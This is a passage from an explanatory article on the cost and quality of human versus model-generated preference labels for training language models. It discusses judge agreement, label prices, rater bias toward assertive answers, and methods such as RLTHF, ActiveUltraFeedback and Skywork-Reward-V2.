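None of these scores measures factual reliability directly. In the dialogue test, the judge picks the more useful and less harmful answer, and its prompt doesn't mention accuracy. For summaries, the judge lists each claim and marks whether the post supports it, which penalises invention, but only about a text the student was given. A student could therefore improve on both tests and still make up more facts, such as birthplaces, when it has no source text.

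To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task themselves:

| Who is compared | Helpful dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 and rater 2 | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| Rater 1 and the judge | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| Rater 2 and the judge | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |

The figures in brackets are Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

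where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if each rater chose independently at their usual rates. The judge agreed with the two people roughly as often as they agreed with each other. On summaries that is a low standard, because the two raters agreed only slightly more than chance would produce. Fifty comparisons also leave a margin of 12 or 13 points either way.

Self-preference and length bias are less of a concern here. The test judge comes from a different model family than the models that wrote and labelled the training data. Students trained on generated data also wrote shorter answers than those trained on human data, so a bias toward longer answers would have lowered their relative scores.

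### How firm is the $13,000?

The price used for human labels comes from a project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, not from the datasets the students trained on. Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied this price from $1.00 to $1.60, but real prices vary much more.

At the $0.30 per label that Dubois and colleagues paid, 10,000 labels cost $3,000. HelpSteer3 would then catch up with the generated data at a budget between about $230, which would buy the 769 pairs that hardly helped, and $3,000. Generated data would still be the better purchase for a developer with $200. But if a professional who earns $50 an hour takes ten minutes per pair, each label costs $8.33 before any supplier's margin, and 10,000 labels would cost over $83,000.

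The results for model-generated labels could also change. An 8-billion-parameter teacher is very small by current standards, and Banerjee and colleagues expect that a stronger one might raise the plateau or reach it at a different cost. They also updated only a small add-on to each student, so the results may differ for larger models or when training the whole model.

### What human labels miss

The calculation with 100 questions of taste assumed that people have no bias. That was generous, and SHP shows how badly it can fail.

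SHP takes its labels from Reddit. One comment counts as better than another on the same post if it was written later and has a higher score. Students trained on SHP did worse than their untrained base models in all three families. Banerjee and colleagues had already limited the data to four question-and-answer forums, taken one pair per post, and kept only pairs where one comment scored more than twice as high as the other. They think the students did worse because votes depend on humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and because forum comments don't read like a chatbot's answers.

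Lee and colleagues also tried SHP, and after they corrected for length, neither human nor PaLM labels produced a meaningful improvement. Replacing the votes with PaLM labels did not help, so the comments themselves are probably part of the problem.

Paid raters have a different weakness in that they can give factual errors too little weight. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 answers and another group scored the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

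They then gave several models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously or with authority, and themselves checked a sample of the answers. They told the crowdworkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google.

| Tone of the answers | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

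The researchers found more errors in the assertive answers, and the crowdworkers found fewer. The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so the differences within their column could be chance, but the gap between the columns for assertive answers is far too large to be chance. Across all the answers, assertiveness and overall quality scores correlated at 0.68.

Models trained to imitate a stronger model pick up its authoritative tone well before its knowledge. Hurried raters would then reward that tone and miss factual mistakes, so switching from model to human preference labels doesn't by itself make answers more reliable. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-motivated annotators, or several annotators per answer.

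Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues noticed that in some summaries the student trained on human labels invented plausible details, such as the poster's age, where the student trained on PaLM's labels did not. This observation remains anecdotal because a blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference.

### Sending people the hard cases

A developer can also have people label only the pairs that are hard for a model to label. In *RLTHF* (2025), a general-purpose model first labels every pair, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels. The reward model's scores on its own training data then show which pairs are hard to label, and people relabel those. After several rounds, according to the paper, the data is as good as fully human-labelled data, with less than half the human work.

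The method depends on finding the pairs that the model mislabels. In a hypothetical case, a developer has 10,000 pairs, a model labels them for a cent each and gets 20% wrong, and people label them correctly for $1.30 each. Human labels for all the pairs would cost $13,000. Having the model label every pair and people relabel 1,000 of them would cost $1,400. If the developer picks those 1,000 at random, the error rate falls from 20% to 18%. If the developer picks the hardest 1,000 and they contain half of the model's mistakes, it falls to 10%.

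So the gain depends on the model being unsure about the labels it gets wrong. A model that consistently prefers the answer with more headings will give stable, confident labels, and people won't check them. Having people also label a small random sample would at least reveal such a bias.

Another way to save money is to choose better pairs before labeling them. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer each request and used an ensemble of small reward models to estimate each answer's quality. They measured the uncertainty of each estimate by how much the reward models disagreed. They then picked two answers likely to differ widely in quality, got a label for that pair and updated the ensemble. The resulting data matched or beat data from fixed selection rules with as little as one-sixth of the labels.

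A model provided those labels, so the saving is unproven for human labelers. If it held for them, human data as useful as 10,000 pairs would cost about $2,200 instead of $13,000. People would probably also find pairs with a wide gap in quality easier to judge, which would improve the low agreement between raters.

### Human labels as a guide for model judges

In the largest open project of this kind, people mainly guide the models that do the labelling. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million to train reward models.

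They began with eight rounds of joint labelling, which produced about a million pairs. In each round, people labelled some pairs with care, and the researchers tested the current reward model on these. For each human-labelled pair, they looked up similar unlabelled ones, taking more of them where the reward model did badly. If the model gave the human choice a probability of $p$, the number was

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

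So eight new pairs were added for each pair the model got wrong, and one for each pair it got right with 90% confidence. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.

The researchers labeled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human involvement. They kept existing labels that matched the reward model's predictions and used language models to label the rest. As a further check, they used a separate reward model trained only on the human labels.

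Liu and colleagues tested individual steps of the first round to find out what the people contributed. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering them with human labels raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with not showing them.

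A further test shows that the human part worked only under certain conditions:

| What the human labellers had | Average score |
|---|---|
| (No new labels) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure | 74.2 |

People who only read the two answers added 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point difference that the choice of pairs alone could make. Nearly all the benefit came from guidance and tools. The full procedure required labellers to check factual claims with a search engine and to run any code. They could consult a language model but had to make the final decision themselves. These "human" labels therefore came from people, search and models together, and differ considerably from what Banerjee and colleagues priced at $1.30.

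The finished 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. On test pairs where the worse answer has the more attractive style, the new model chose correctly 86.5% of the time, against 54.0% for the older one, and on a factuality test it scored 84.6 against 74.1. The public labels that the project started from were often wrong. When the researchers took pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, swapped the preferred and rejected answers and added them to the training data, the average rose to 88.6.

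Careful labels like these cost more per pair, and the tests did not hold spending equal across labelling methods. At ten minutes a pair and $50 an hour, $13,000 pays for about 1,560 pairs. Spread across ordinary training data, that many would help little, judging by the small early gains from HelpSteer3. In the Skywork design, though, each pair also helps find the reward model's weak spots and serves as an example for the models that label millions of others.
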